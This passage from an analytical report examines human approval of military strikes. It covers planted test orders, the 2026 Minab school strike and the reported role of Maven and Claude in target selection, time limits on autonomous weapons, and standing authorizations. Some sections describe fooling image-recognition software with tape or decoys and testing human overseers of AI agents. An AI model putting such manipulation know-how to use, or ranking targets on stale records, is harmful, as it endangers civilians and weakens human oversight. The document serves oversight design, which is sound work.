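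Comparing effects statements with outcomes tests the people who wrote the statements more than the people who signed. To test the signers, the command needs forecasts they made themselves, such as the estimate the colonel writes down before seeing the targeting software's score.

Suppose 90 of 100 warehouses turn out to hold drone parts. One signer gave every warehouse a 90 percent chance, which was correct on average but did not separate the good targets from the bad. Another gave 80 of them a 95 percent chance and the other 20 a 70 percent chance. If 76 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 held parts, the second signer was equally accurate on average and also knew which targets were doubtful.

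Judging approvals by their outcomes takes months of data, and the command may not be able to find out what was inside a building it bombed. It also learns little about orders that signers refused, because nobody carried them out. A strike can also turn out well by luck, so a good outcome doesn't show that the signer understood the risk.

### Planting flawed orders

In a *seeded test*, a testing office puts a deliberately flawed order into the approval queue, with safeguards that prevent anyone from carrying it out, and records whether the signers notice the flaw.

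Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

The practice exists partly because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that when threats are rare, screeners become more inclined to call a bag safe, so they miss more of the threats that do appear. Inserting false threats makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real bags. Signers have the same problem if nearly every order they see is sound.

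Anthropic tested its permission requests by inserting a request to run a clearly dangerous command into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake. Even with these limitations, such a low refusal rate is a serious warning about asking people to approve one routine item after another.

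People did better in an experiment with more frequent faults. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved each action separately blocked about 60 percent of the seven. The two experiments differed in too many ways for frequency alone to explain the gap, but its direction is consistent with the airport research.

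Seeded tests may therefore make signers more alert as well as measure how alert they are. That is a benefit, but a catch rate measured during heavy testing may not hold once the tests stop. More alert signers can also refuse more sound orders. The office must count those refusals too, because a signer who refused 85 percent of all orders without reading them would catch about 85 percent of the planted flaws. A signer should get credit for a catch only if they name the flaw.

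### What 17 catches out of 20 would prove

Suppose a command plants 20 flawed orders and its signers catch 17, or 85 percent. With so few tests, luck has a large effect on the result. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true catch rate, calculated with the Wilson method, is 64 to 95 percent.

The result makes it unlikely that the signers catch only half of such flaws, since they would then have about a 0.1 percent chance of catching 17 or more out of 20. It doesn't rule out a catch rate of 70 percent, which would produce a result this good about one time in nine. If 50 real orders a day have flaws like the planted ones, a catch rate of 95 percent lets two or three through each day, while a rate of 64 percent lets through 18.

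More tests narrow the range:

| Flaws caught | Catch rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% |
| 340 of 400 | 85% | 81% to 88% |

The command would need about 250 tests with the same 85 percent result to claim that signers catch at least 80 percent of flaws. It would need about 300 tests with no misses to show with 95 percent confidence that signers miss fewer than 1 percent.

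If the office plants one flawed order a day among the 50 most serious orders, 250 tests take more than eight months. Each test also requires three half-hour reviews, so all 250 take 375 person-hours. A large command can spare that time, but a small headquarters that handles two serious orders a week could never run enough tests without overwhelming its signers with planted orders. It would have to pool results with similar headquarters or rely on exercises.

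The interval accounts only for chance. It applies to real orders only if the planted flaws resemble real ones, and more tests can't correct for a mismatch. If all 20 orders had wrong coordinates, the signers might have caught 17 by comparing two lines of digits, and the result would not show whether they would notice a missing pumping station. Anthropic's sample of 1,053 testers gives a narrow interval, about 12 to 16 percent, but that precision doesn't help predict how a colonel would perform.

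An average can also hide a weak signer. Suppose five signers each take four of the 20 tests. Four of them catch every flaw and the fifth catches only one, for a total of 17. The fifth signer may be careless or unlucky, since the interval for one catch in four runs from about 5 to 70 percent. This result would justify testing that signer further, but not a reprimand.

### Keeping a test from becoming a strike

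The fake threats used to test airport screeners are only pictures, but a test order planted in a live command system could kill people if the safeguards failed. Anthropic kept its test safe by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. A command system should not copy that method, because it requires software that can show signers something different from what they are signing. Thieves used this kind of false display to get Bybit's signers to approve the theft.

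A safer design shows the signer the flawed order unaltered. If the signer approves it, the software records the decision without producing a signature, so the test never creates a validly signed order to bomb a school. Attackers who took control of this feature could block real approvals, which is serious, but they could not use it to obtain false ones.

A second barrier should keep test orders from being carried out if the first fails. The software that issues release codes could accept only orders on the planners' register of real missions, which the testing office cannot edit. A test order would then lack the code that every real order needs, and crews could not carry it out. This is better than labelling test orders for crews to ignore, because the strike would go ahead if the label were lost.

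The test should end as soon as the last signer has decided, before the order reaches anyone who arms aircraft or diverts a surveillance drone. The office should then tell the signers what the flaw was. It should also tell the duty officer about each test in advance, so that the whole staff doesn't respond to an objection to a false order by looking for evidence about a target nobody plans to strike.

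Signers should know that tests take place, but not when. The risk is that a signer who sees something strange in a real order may assume it is a test and approve it, thinking nothing will happen. Everyone must therefore treat every order as real. The office should not plant false orders where crews have only seconds to act. A crew defending a ship from missiles, for example, should practice on a simulator, because a false alarm in the live system could distract it from a real missile.

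### How signers learn to pass

People who know how an inspector will judge them can raise their scores without improving their work. In Ontario, reported use of the surgical safety checklist rose from 92 percent in the spring of 2010 to at least 98 percent once public reporting began, with no measurable benefit to patients. Similarly, if a command expects a certain number of refusals, signers can meet that number by refusing orders over spelling mistakes.

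Seeded tests are harder to satisfy this way, but signers can learn which flaws the testing office tends to plant. If most test orders have wrong coordinates, signers will check the coordinates and skim the rest. Their scores will rise while they become less likely to notice an outdated image or an omitted hospital. The office can detect this by saving some kinds of flaw for later tests. If signers catch 90 percent of the familiar kinds but only 55 percent of a new one, they have mostly learned which flaws to expect.

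Signers can also warn each other. If one of them tells the others that an order is a fake, the result is spoiled for all five, so the office should not reveal a test until everyone has decided. Commanders have a reason to spread such warnings if their own evaluations depend on the catch rate. The office should therefore report to someone outside the command, such as an inspector general, and schedule tests without telling the commander.

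Strict pass marks make cheating more tempting and are often unfair. If each signer gets 20 tests a month and must catch at least 80 percent, a signer who really catches 85 percent of flaws will fail about one month in six through bad luck. A bad month justifies extra training but not the loss of a promotion, and officers who fear losing one will put more effort into spotting the tests than into reading the orders.

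An inspector can also watch a few approvals from start to finish, as the Danish researchers did with operations. Watching every approval would take too long, and people may behave better when they know someone is watching. But the surgical teams in Copenhagen knew about the cameras and still left out half of the checklist, so observation can reveal habits people no longer notice in themselves.

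## What happened to review in the Iran strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, as O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One target on the first day was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The order to attack the school had the kind of flaw that a testing office might plant in an approval queue. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so much of the public account of how the strike was approved comes from anonymous officials.

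### The school

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images analyzed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A play area has been visible on Google Earth since 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security notes that the school's website had been online for years.

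The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, school staff heard at about 9:40 a.m. that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. One father who lived nearby picked up his son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Many other children were still waiting. The missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound.

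Counts of the dead differ. Doctors at the local hospital had at least 108 bodies by that evening. Reuters (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students had died. Other Iranian officials gave a total of at least 175. Iranian state media settled on 168, which Associated Press presents as the total, while CNN says it covers only the children and that 14 adults also died. The research group Airwars spent months identifying victims from public sources. It named 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff, and puts the total between 157 and 168. This range is the best supported because it is based on named victims, though it could miss people whose families were afraid to speak.

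US military investigators concluded early on that the United States was responsible, officials told The New York Times in March. ProPublica notes that no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawk cruise missiles, one of which hit the base next to the school. Israel says it neither carried out nor vetted the strike, according to Newser. President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might be the cause, but said he doubted that anyone could ever establish what happened.

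### How the building became a target

Several organizations handle a target before a commander decides whether to strike it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains records of foreign sites, including a code for the type of site. If a record is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with pictures from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite imagery. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, then set the coordinates for the weapon and check the information they have received.

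People familiar with the investigation told The New York Times that the DIA's record still labeled the school as part of the base, and that Central Command used that record to set the coordinates. Other sources told The Washington Post that the record listed the building as a factory. The record was wrong by either account, because the building had been a school for about ten years.

Central Command also used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials said it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. At the time, Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes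 a smaller role, in which Claude helps intelligence officers find places of interest but does not create targets.

Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is compatible with an error in the DIA's records. If the record listed the building as a naval facility, software that ranked naval facilities could rank it highly without any new evidence about what was inside. An officer who saw both the record and the recommendation might mistake the recommendation for independent confirmation of the record it was based on.

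### Where the checks failed

An analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. An unnamed US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier, but that the finding did not spread to the other agencies and staffs that needed it.

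The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office warned of long-standing problems. Officials reviewed the Minab site several times without correcting the entry. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Each new validation would have made the entry look more thoroughly checked, even if the reviewer had only confirmed what the previous reviewer wrote.

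US targeting rules also provide for *target vetting*, a separate, optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Neither comment shows whether Central Command vetted its targets. Making the step optional was a mistake either way, because commanders are most likely to skip it when they have too many targets to review, which is also when errors are most likely.

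The most serious allegation is that senior commanders knew their information was old. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cites three anonymous sources who said that warnings in the military's databases marked the intelligence on potential targets as badly out of date. Commanders approved the strikes anyway, which two of the sources attributed to "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared in the platform officers used to develop targets. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

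The fullest summary of CNN's first report is Yuan's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In this account, Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers for targets just before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts were short of time, so they first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile weapons that directly threatened US forces. Many less important targets still had old records when the war began, and some of the information was ten years old.

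Checking mobile weapons first made sense if the analysts could not check everything. But the locations of mobile weapons have to be rechecked shortly before a strike anyway, while a building can be checked weeks in advance. The commanders could also have left unchecked buildings off the first day's list. If CNN's sources are right, the analysts ran out of time and the commanders then treated the unchecked records as good enough.

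Cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm may have removed another chance to find the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, who had led its assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. They also weakened the program that was supposed to put red teams into targeting. An anonymous former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of these changes.

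The evidence does not fully support that claim. Bryant also said everyone knew the no-strike list was out of date while he still worked there, so a fully staffed office might not have checked Minab in time. The cuts still made it less likely that anyone would find the school, because they removed people whose job was to look for such errors.

### Bad records, AI or haste?

Officials who blame human error have the strongest case about how the mistake began. The record was already wrong in 2019, before the military used AI to choose targets on this scale. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says analysts missed subtle changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. An internet search could have found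 that information. The changes may have been less subtle than the article says, given the sports field and painted walls.

The military has made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA, using old maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Other officials blame too much reliance on AI, according to press reports that O'Connor cites. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on the software by accepting whatever it recommends. To settle the question, the Pentagon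 would have to disclose what Maven displayed about the school and what the approving officer did with it.

AI probably mattered more because it increased the number of targets. A wrong record does harm only when someone acts on it, and a staff with software that can quickly assemble 1,000 targets will act on more old records than a slower staff could. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies what the military already does. But a slower campaign might still have hit the school. The administration had made Iran's navy a top priority, so the base at Minab could have been near the top of a much shorter list.

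Most of the accounts are consistent with time pressure. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, and that mistakes will follow. He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Hitting every possible target on the first day was therefore less urgent than it may have seemed.

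The command was also partly responsible for the shortage of time. Kaine describes the first day's targets as "preselected", and the United States helped choose the date of the attack. If comparing a building's record with a recent picture takes half an hour, 13 people could check 1,000 buildings in a working week. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional headquarters. The task was not impossibly large, although the analysts had other work and some sites would take longer than half an hour.

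The reported 20-second reviews of people whom Lavender marked as suspected fighters in Gaza raise a similar question about how much time a reviewer needs. At that speed, one officer could get through 1,000 names in less than six hours. The Israeli officers who described the reviews to *+972* spoke anonymously. The Israeli military replied in 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts of the reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the officers were describing what they did rather than what the rules required.

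The length of a review matters less than what the reviewer can see. Twenty seconds was hardly enough to judge whether a man in Gaza was a fighter. In Minab, a reviewer with a clear, recent picture of the playground might have stopped the strike in the same 20 seconds, but might not have stopped it in an hour with a file that labeled the site a "naval facility".

### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

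The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and put a general from outside Central Command in charge. Investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from the planners to the people who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). Members of Congress say the general submitted a report in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end".

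Central Command was still examining the findings in July. A US official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Kaine asked for answers by 14 August, including about the formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, almost nine months after the strike. After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

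Complicated failures take longer to investigate, and some details of how the military finds targets must stay secret. But neither is a good reason to withhold an unclassified summary of whether vetting took place, who saw the warnings and why the strike went ahead.

The military may also have been slow to learn from the strike. US forces normally assess a strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its target and what it damaged. In the third, analysts study all the available intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage for Minab by early July, and that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage. One of the sources said the two could have run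 at the same time.

US and Israeli forces struck about 12,000 more targets in the month after the first day. If some of those targets came from the same database, officers needed to know at once which entries they could not trust. Lewis considers such checks more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI tools cannot tell whether they are making things better or worse.

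### Changes since the strike

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want to fix the problem with more automation. Software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and alert a person to any mismatch. The Pentagon has since announced a program for AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

An automatic comparison would probably have flagged the school, and it would need few staff. If the software flagged 100 of 1,000 targets and each flag took half an hour to resolve, seven people could clear them all in a day. But Central Command's databases reportedly already had warnings, and commanders overrode them. A new alert would help only if officers had to look at the site before dismissing it. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

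Linking the databases is just as important, since a link between two systems would have shown the analyst's note to the people who kept revalidating the target. The DIA, which runs both the old database and its replacement, did not directly address their flaws or the delay when Bloomberg asked. The investigators' findings and any changes they recommended remain unpublished.

### Would the four remedies have saved the school?

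An effects statement would have shown the commander how old the information was, but CNN's sources say senior commanders already had warnings about that. If its author had copied the label "naval facility" from the database, the statement would have repeated the error and made the expected harm to civilians look low. It could have saved the school if its author had been required to describe what a recent picture showed. A satellite image from December 2025 showed many people apparently playing in the yard, according to Yuan.

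Even older images might have revealed the error. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, after the fence and the playground had appeared. If that is correct, the main problem was that nobody compared the images with the label, and requiring newer images would not solve it.

In an adversarial briefing, a critic who examined this building would have had a good chance of exposing the mistake. If critics could brief signers on only 50 of 1,000 targets, picked at random, they would have had a 5 percent chance of including it. A quick search on every target would have been better. At five minutes each, 1,000 searches take about 83 hours, or one working day for 11 people, some of whom would have to read Persian. Critics could also have challenged the whole list by asking how many of its entries carried a warning.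 That would have helped only if the commander had been willing to remove or postpone those targets, which is doubtful if he or she had already ignored the same warnings in the database.

Of the four remedies, an enforced delay would probably have had the best chance of preventing the strike, provided that it ended only when someone had checked the building. Waiting two days without a check would have changed nothing, because the database had been wrong for years. But if the software had blocked every fixed target with an overdue check, the officers would have had to look at the site or leave it off the list. Because the building could not move, hitting it a few days later would have made little military difference, although sailors and equipment might have left the base by then.

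This assumes that the commanders who wanted the strikes could not suspend the rule, and that the duty officer who grants waivers would have resisted pressure from the Pentagon on the first day of a war. With hundreds of requests arriving at once, that officer might have approved them all. A limit on waivers would at least have forced the command to decide which unchecked targets it needed most, and a minor building on a naval base would probably not have been one of them.

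A dissent channel might not have helped the analyst who wrote the note in 2019. There was no order to object to yet, and the analyst may have assumed that the correction had reached the database. To help, the channel would have had to keep the note attached to the site and require anyone revalidating the site to answer it first. That would have needed the link between systems that was missing.

Officers who saw the warnings in February 2026 could have used a dissent channel to pause the strike, but they had reason to fear the consequences. In 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One of CNN's sources believes leaders avoided a full review of the Minab strike because they did not want a repeat of that episode. An officer who had seen the director lose his job might not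 have trusted a promise of protection, particularly when the Pentagon was pressing for more targets.

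## Approving actions that machines take in seconds

The officers who approved the strike on the Minab school could have checked the building weeks earlier, but a ship's crew facing a missile may have less than a minute, and some weapons leave no time for a person to decide anything. Such weapons are becoming more common. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027.

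### The case for speed

A missile flying five meters above the sea stays below the horizon until it is about 28 kilometers from a ship whose radar is 20 meters up. At 300 meters per second, it hits the ship about 90 seconds later. A supersonic missile can cover the same distance in half a minute. The ship's last defense may be a gun with an effective range of about 1.5 kilometers, which the slower missile crosses in five seconds. A five-second pause at that point would leave the gun no time to stop it. Tank crews have even less time. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* notes that the systems protecting tanks destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds.

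Speed can also decide a fight between two armed machines. If two drone boats meet and only one needs a person's permission to fire, the other will probably fire first. ARI wants a mandatory delay, but admits this would put US forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia used weapons without one. Hesitation can also get people killed, as it did on the frigate *Stark*.

ARI thinks the case for autonomy is strongest when an enemy jams the radio link to a weapon. A drone that has lost contact with its operator has to act alone or give up its mission. But the operator also cannot call it back, so a mistake is more dangerous.

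These arguments are much better for some actions than for others.

| Action | Time available | How strong is the case for speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an incoming shell or missile | Milliseconds to about a minute | Very strong, because waiting can kill the people under attack |
| Fire at an approaching aircraft or boat with people aboard | Seconds to several minutes | Mixed, because it may be an attacker or an airliner |
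| Let a jammed drone hunt for soldiers or vehicles | As long as its fuel or battery lasts | Weak unless the targets are about to attack, since the drone can usually leave without firing |
| Bomb a building on a target list | Hours or days | Very weak |

The need for speed in missile defense doesn't justify haste everywhere else. In Iran, software helped US forces choose large numbers of fixed targets quickly, but waiting a few more seconds, or even days, would have made little difference to most strikes on buildings. An opponent's speed matters when two forces are shooting at each other, but it is a poor reason to skip checking a fixed target such as a warehouse.

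### A five-second minimum

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. The rule would apply to attacks on people and on platforms, such as ships, aircraft and vehicles, but not to systems that shoot down incoming munitions. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. They could also require a longer wait, for example where many civilians live nearby.

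The five-second figure comes largely from research on drivers taking back control from automated cars, which ARI calls a close civilian analogy. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and keep improving it until about seven, so five seconds is in the middle of that range.

The main study it cites, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), is less encouraging. Participants watched animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then showed where the other cars had been and how fast they were moving. Their judgments of position stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20. An officer watching an unknown aircraft needs to judge both, and also has to work out what the aircraft is and why it is there,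 whereas the participants already knew they were looking at cars.

ARI takes its upper limit from research on telling friendly troops from enemies. A study by Bryant and Smith (2011) for Canada's defense research agency found that people did significantly worse when the positions on their displays were about ten seconds old. That finding supports keeping displays current, but it doesn't justify limiting thinking time to ten seconds, because a display can keep updating while the operator thinks.

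Five seconds is enough to react to something obvious. An operator could glance at a picture, see a school bus and press stop, or read 20 words at 240 words a minute, but could not ask how old the picture was, call an analyst or compare alternatives. Informed approval is possible in that time only if the operator already understands most of the situation. Someone who has watched a boat for an hour may need only a few seconds to judge its latest turn, but someone who has just sat down will mostly be guessing.

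The windows can also overlap. If software recommends attacking 20 boats at once, an operator has five seconds for the whole group, or a quarter of a second for each boat. A rule that measures time per recommendation would count all 20 attacks as properly reviewed.

ARI acknowledges that a delay does not guarantee meaningful oversight, and that operators also need training and clear displays. Its better argument is that a weapon that must wait five seconds has to be designed so that someone can stop it. Human control then becomes the default, and anyone who wants to remove it has to explain why. The delay would be worthwhile for non-urgent attacks on people and vehicles, since the wait would have almost no disadvantage.

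The five-second minimum could become the usual practice. A manufacturer could add a five-second countdown and advertise the weapon as legally compliant, and a commander with hours to spare could approve strikes in five seconds. Congress could reduce this risk by reserving the minimum for urgent attacks and requiring a full review of planned ones. It should also require that someone other than the commander who wants to move faster decide whether to grant the waiver.

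### What operators did with the time they had

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defense battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw what looked like a missile coming straight at them. They checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none, and fired in what they believed was self-defense.

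ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, and cites the accident as a case in which a person was nominally in control but could only watch. If so, the accident is weak evidence for a five-second rule, because a longer window was too short. ARI concedes that five seconds might not have prevented it.

The British board of inquiry, by contrast, estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. It concluded that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. A delay might therefore have saved the Tornado by giving the computer more data, even if the operators had learned nothing. This is some support for a short pause, but the proposed five-second rule exempts defense against incoming missiles. The Patriot had misclassified the jet as one, so the rule would not have required the crew to wait.

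Much of the trouble began long before anyone saw the jet. The board criticized the system's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles because they covered many types found around the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which limited the information the crew could get from other units. Their training emphasized recognizing threats more than false alarms. An official who reviewed the criteria before the war would have had weeks to narrow them.

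The crew of the *Vincennes* had more time before they shot down the Iranian airliner. On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, they detected an aircraft that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by civilian and military planes. The Navy's investigation found that the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. In that time the crew sent repeated radio warnings. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

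Crew members also told the captain that the aircraft was transmitting a military identification code and descending toward the ship. Both reports were wrong, as the ship's computer had recorded a civilian code and a steady climb. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* judged the aircraft not to be a threat, partly because his crew had detected no attack radar. The *Vincennes* fired two missiles, and everyone aboard the airliner died.

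Here the machine had the correct data, and people misread or misreported it. Stress and expectation of an attack probably contributed. A longer wait might have let someone compare the reports with the recorded altitude, but the crew had more than three minutes and became more certain of the wrong answer in that time. A better display, such as one that showed in large letters that the aircraft was climbing, could have helped more.

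A few extra seconds can therefore help if new data arrives or someone already has a specific doubt, but they do little to replace good criteria, training and displays, which have to be ready beforehand.

### Deliberating before the fight

The main alternative to approving each shot is a standing authorization. It gives officials days to think, but they have to approve a set of possible events instead of one event they can see.

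Suppose a frigate is about to escort tankers through a strait where an enemy has used missiles and explosive drone boats. The captain asks for permission to let the ship's defenses fire automatically. A reasonable authorization might contain these limits:

| Limit | What the frigate's authorization permits |
|---|---|
| Area | Targets within 15 kilometers of the ship, but none over land |
| Target class | Missiles and drone boats heading for the convoy, but no vessel or aircraft that may have people aboard |
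| Number | Six attacks on drone boats and 30 interceptions of missiles |
| Permitted harm | No expected civilian deaths, and no firing if debris is likely to hit a tanker |
| Expiry | 12 hours after activation, or when the convoy leaves the strait, whichever comes first |
| Return to human control | A civilian transponder signal, disagreement between two sensors, loss of the link to other ships' radar, or an unexpected software restart |

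The limit on target class is the hardest to enforce. The frigate's software may mistake a fishing boat for a drone boat, just as the Patriot mistook a jet for a missile. The authorization therefore has to state what evidence is enough, such as a radar track plus a camera image showing nobody aboard. Requiring a second sensor helps only if it doesn't always fail in the same cases as the first.

The conditions for returning control must also ensure that someone is ready to take it. If the ship reaches its limit of 30 interceptions in the middle of an attack, switching off its missile defense could kill the crew. The system should warn the captain after 20, so that the captain can extend the limit before it runs out. For drone boats, which are slower, the system can stop after six attacks and wait for a decision.

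All four remedies work better for a standing authorization than for a single urgent shot. The effects statement would give the error rate in conditions like those in the strait, including haze, crowded shipping lanes and jamming. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but only 30 percent of the time in snow. A signer who saw only the average accuracy would underestimate the risk of error in snow.

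The statement should also combine the error rate with the number of permitted attacks. If each of the six attacks on drone boats has a 2 percent chance of hitting a civilian vessel, the chance of at least one mistake is about 11 percent. Raising the limit to 30 attacks would increase it to about 45 percent, even though no individual shot would be riskier. These figures assume the errors are independent, but a flaw that makes the software misread every boat of one type could cause several deaths in a row.

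This information could also come from a "model card", which ARI proposes that the Pentagon require before awarding a contract. A model card is a standard document that lists the data used to train a system, its known failures, and the situations in which it should not be used. The signers could then compare the strait with the conditions in which the manufacturer tested the weapon. A model card would be most useful if someone other than the manufacturer checked it.

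For the adversarial briefing, a red team could spend a day in a simulator trying to make the frigate fire on a ferry or an airliner. It should be free to jam radios, fake signals and place fishing boats beside drones. If it succeeds, the planners have to change the limits or explain why the enemy could not do the same.

An enforced delay of two or three days between approval and activation would give other experts time to inspect the limits. As with single orders, the delay should apply to any widening of the permission, but not to narrowing it or turning the weapon off.

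Dissent must remain possible after activation. Any officer on watch should be able to return a weapon to manual control, and each signer should be able to ask the duty officer to suspend the authorization. An officer who switches off missile defense may be wrong, with fatal results, so the rules should protect honest judgments but not recklessness. Expiry also makes dissent easier, because the authorization ends unless people renew it, and nobody has to persuade a superior to cancel it.

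Preparing such an authorization takes time, but each one covers many shots. If ten people each spend four hours reviewing the frigate's authorization, that is 40 person-hours, or more than one person-hour for each of the 36 attacks and interceptions it permits, compared with five seconds under the proposed minimum. For repeated trips through the same strait, the staff could mostly review what had changed.

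### Interactions nobody has seen

A serious weakness of standing authorizations is that the signers must judge situations that have not happened yet, including ones that no test has covered. An enemy will look for those untested situations. ARI describes experiments in which pieces of tape made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. A navy could put similar markings on a boat, or tow a decoy next to a civilian ship to draw fire toward the ship. In June 2026, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the Pentagon that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident, and that a host country might then restrict US bases or flights.

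Two systems can also cause trouble together that neither would cause alone. Suppose two navies each program their drone boats to answer every shot with two shots three seconds later. If one boat fires once by accident, the other side fires two shots back and gets four in return. The tenth reply, 30 seconds after the accident, would contain 1,024 shots. Officials reviewing either program separately might have considered it a modest form of self-defense.

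A limit on the number of shots would stop one side's part in this exchange even if nobody had predicted it. With six permitted shots, the boats that started the exchange would fire one, then four, and then their last one after 12 seconds. They could still intercept incoming missiles, but a person would have to approve further attacks on the enemy's boats. The other side might continue, but the limit gives somebody a chance to discover the accident before the exchange gets much larger.

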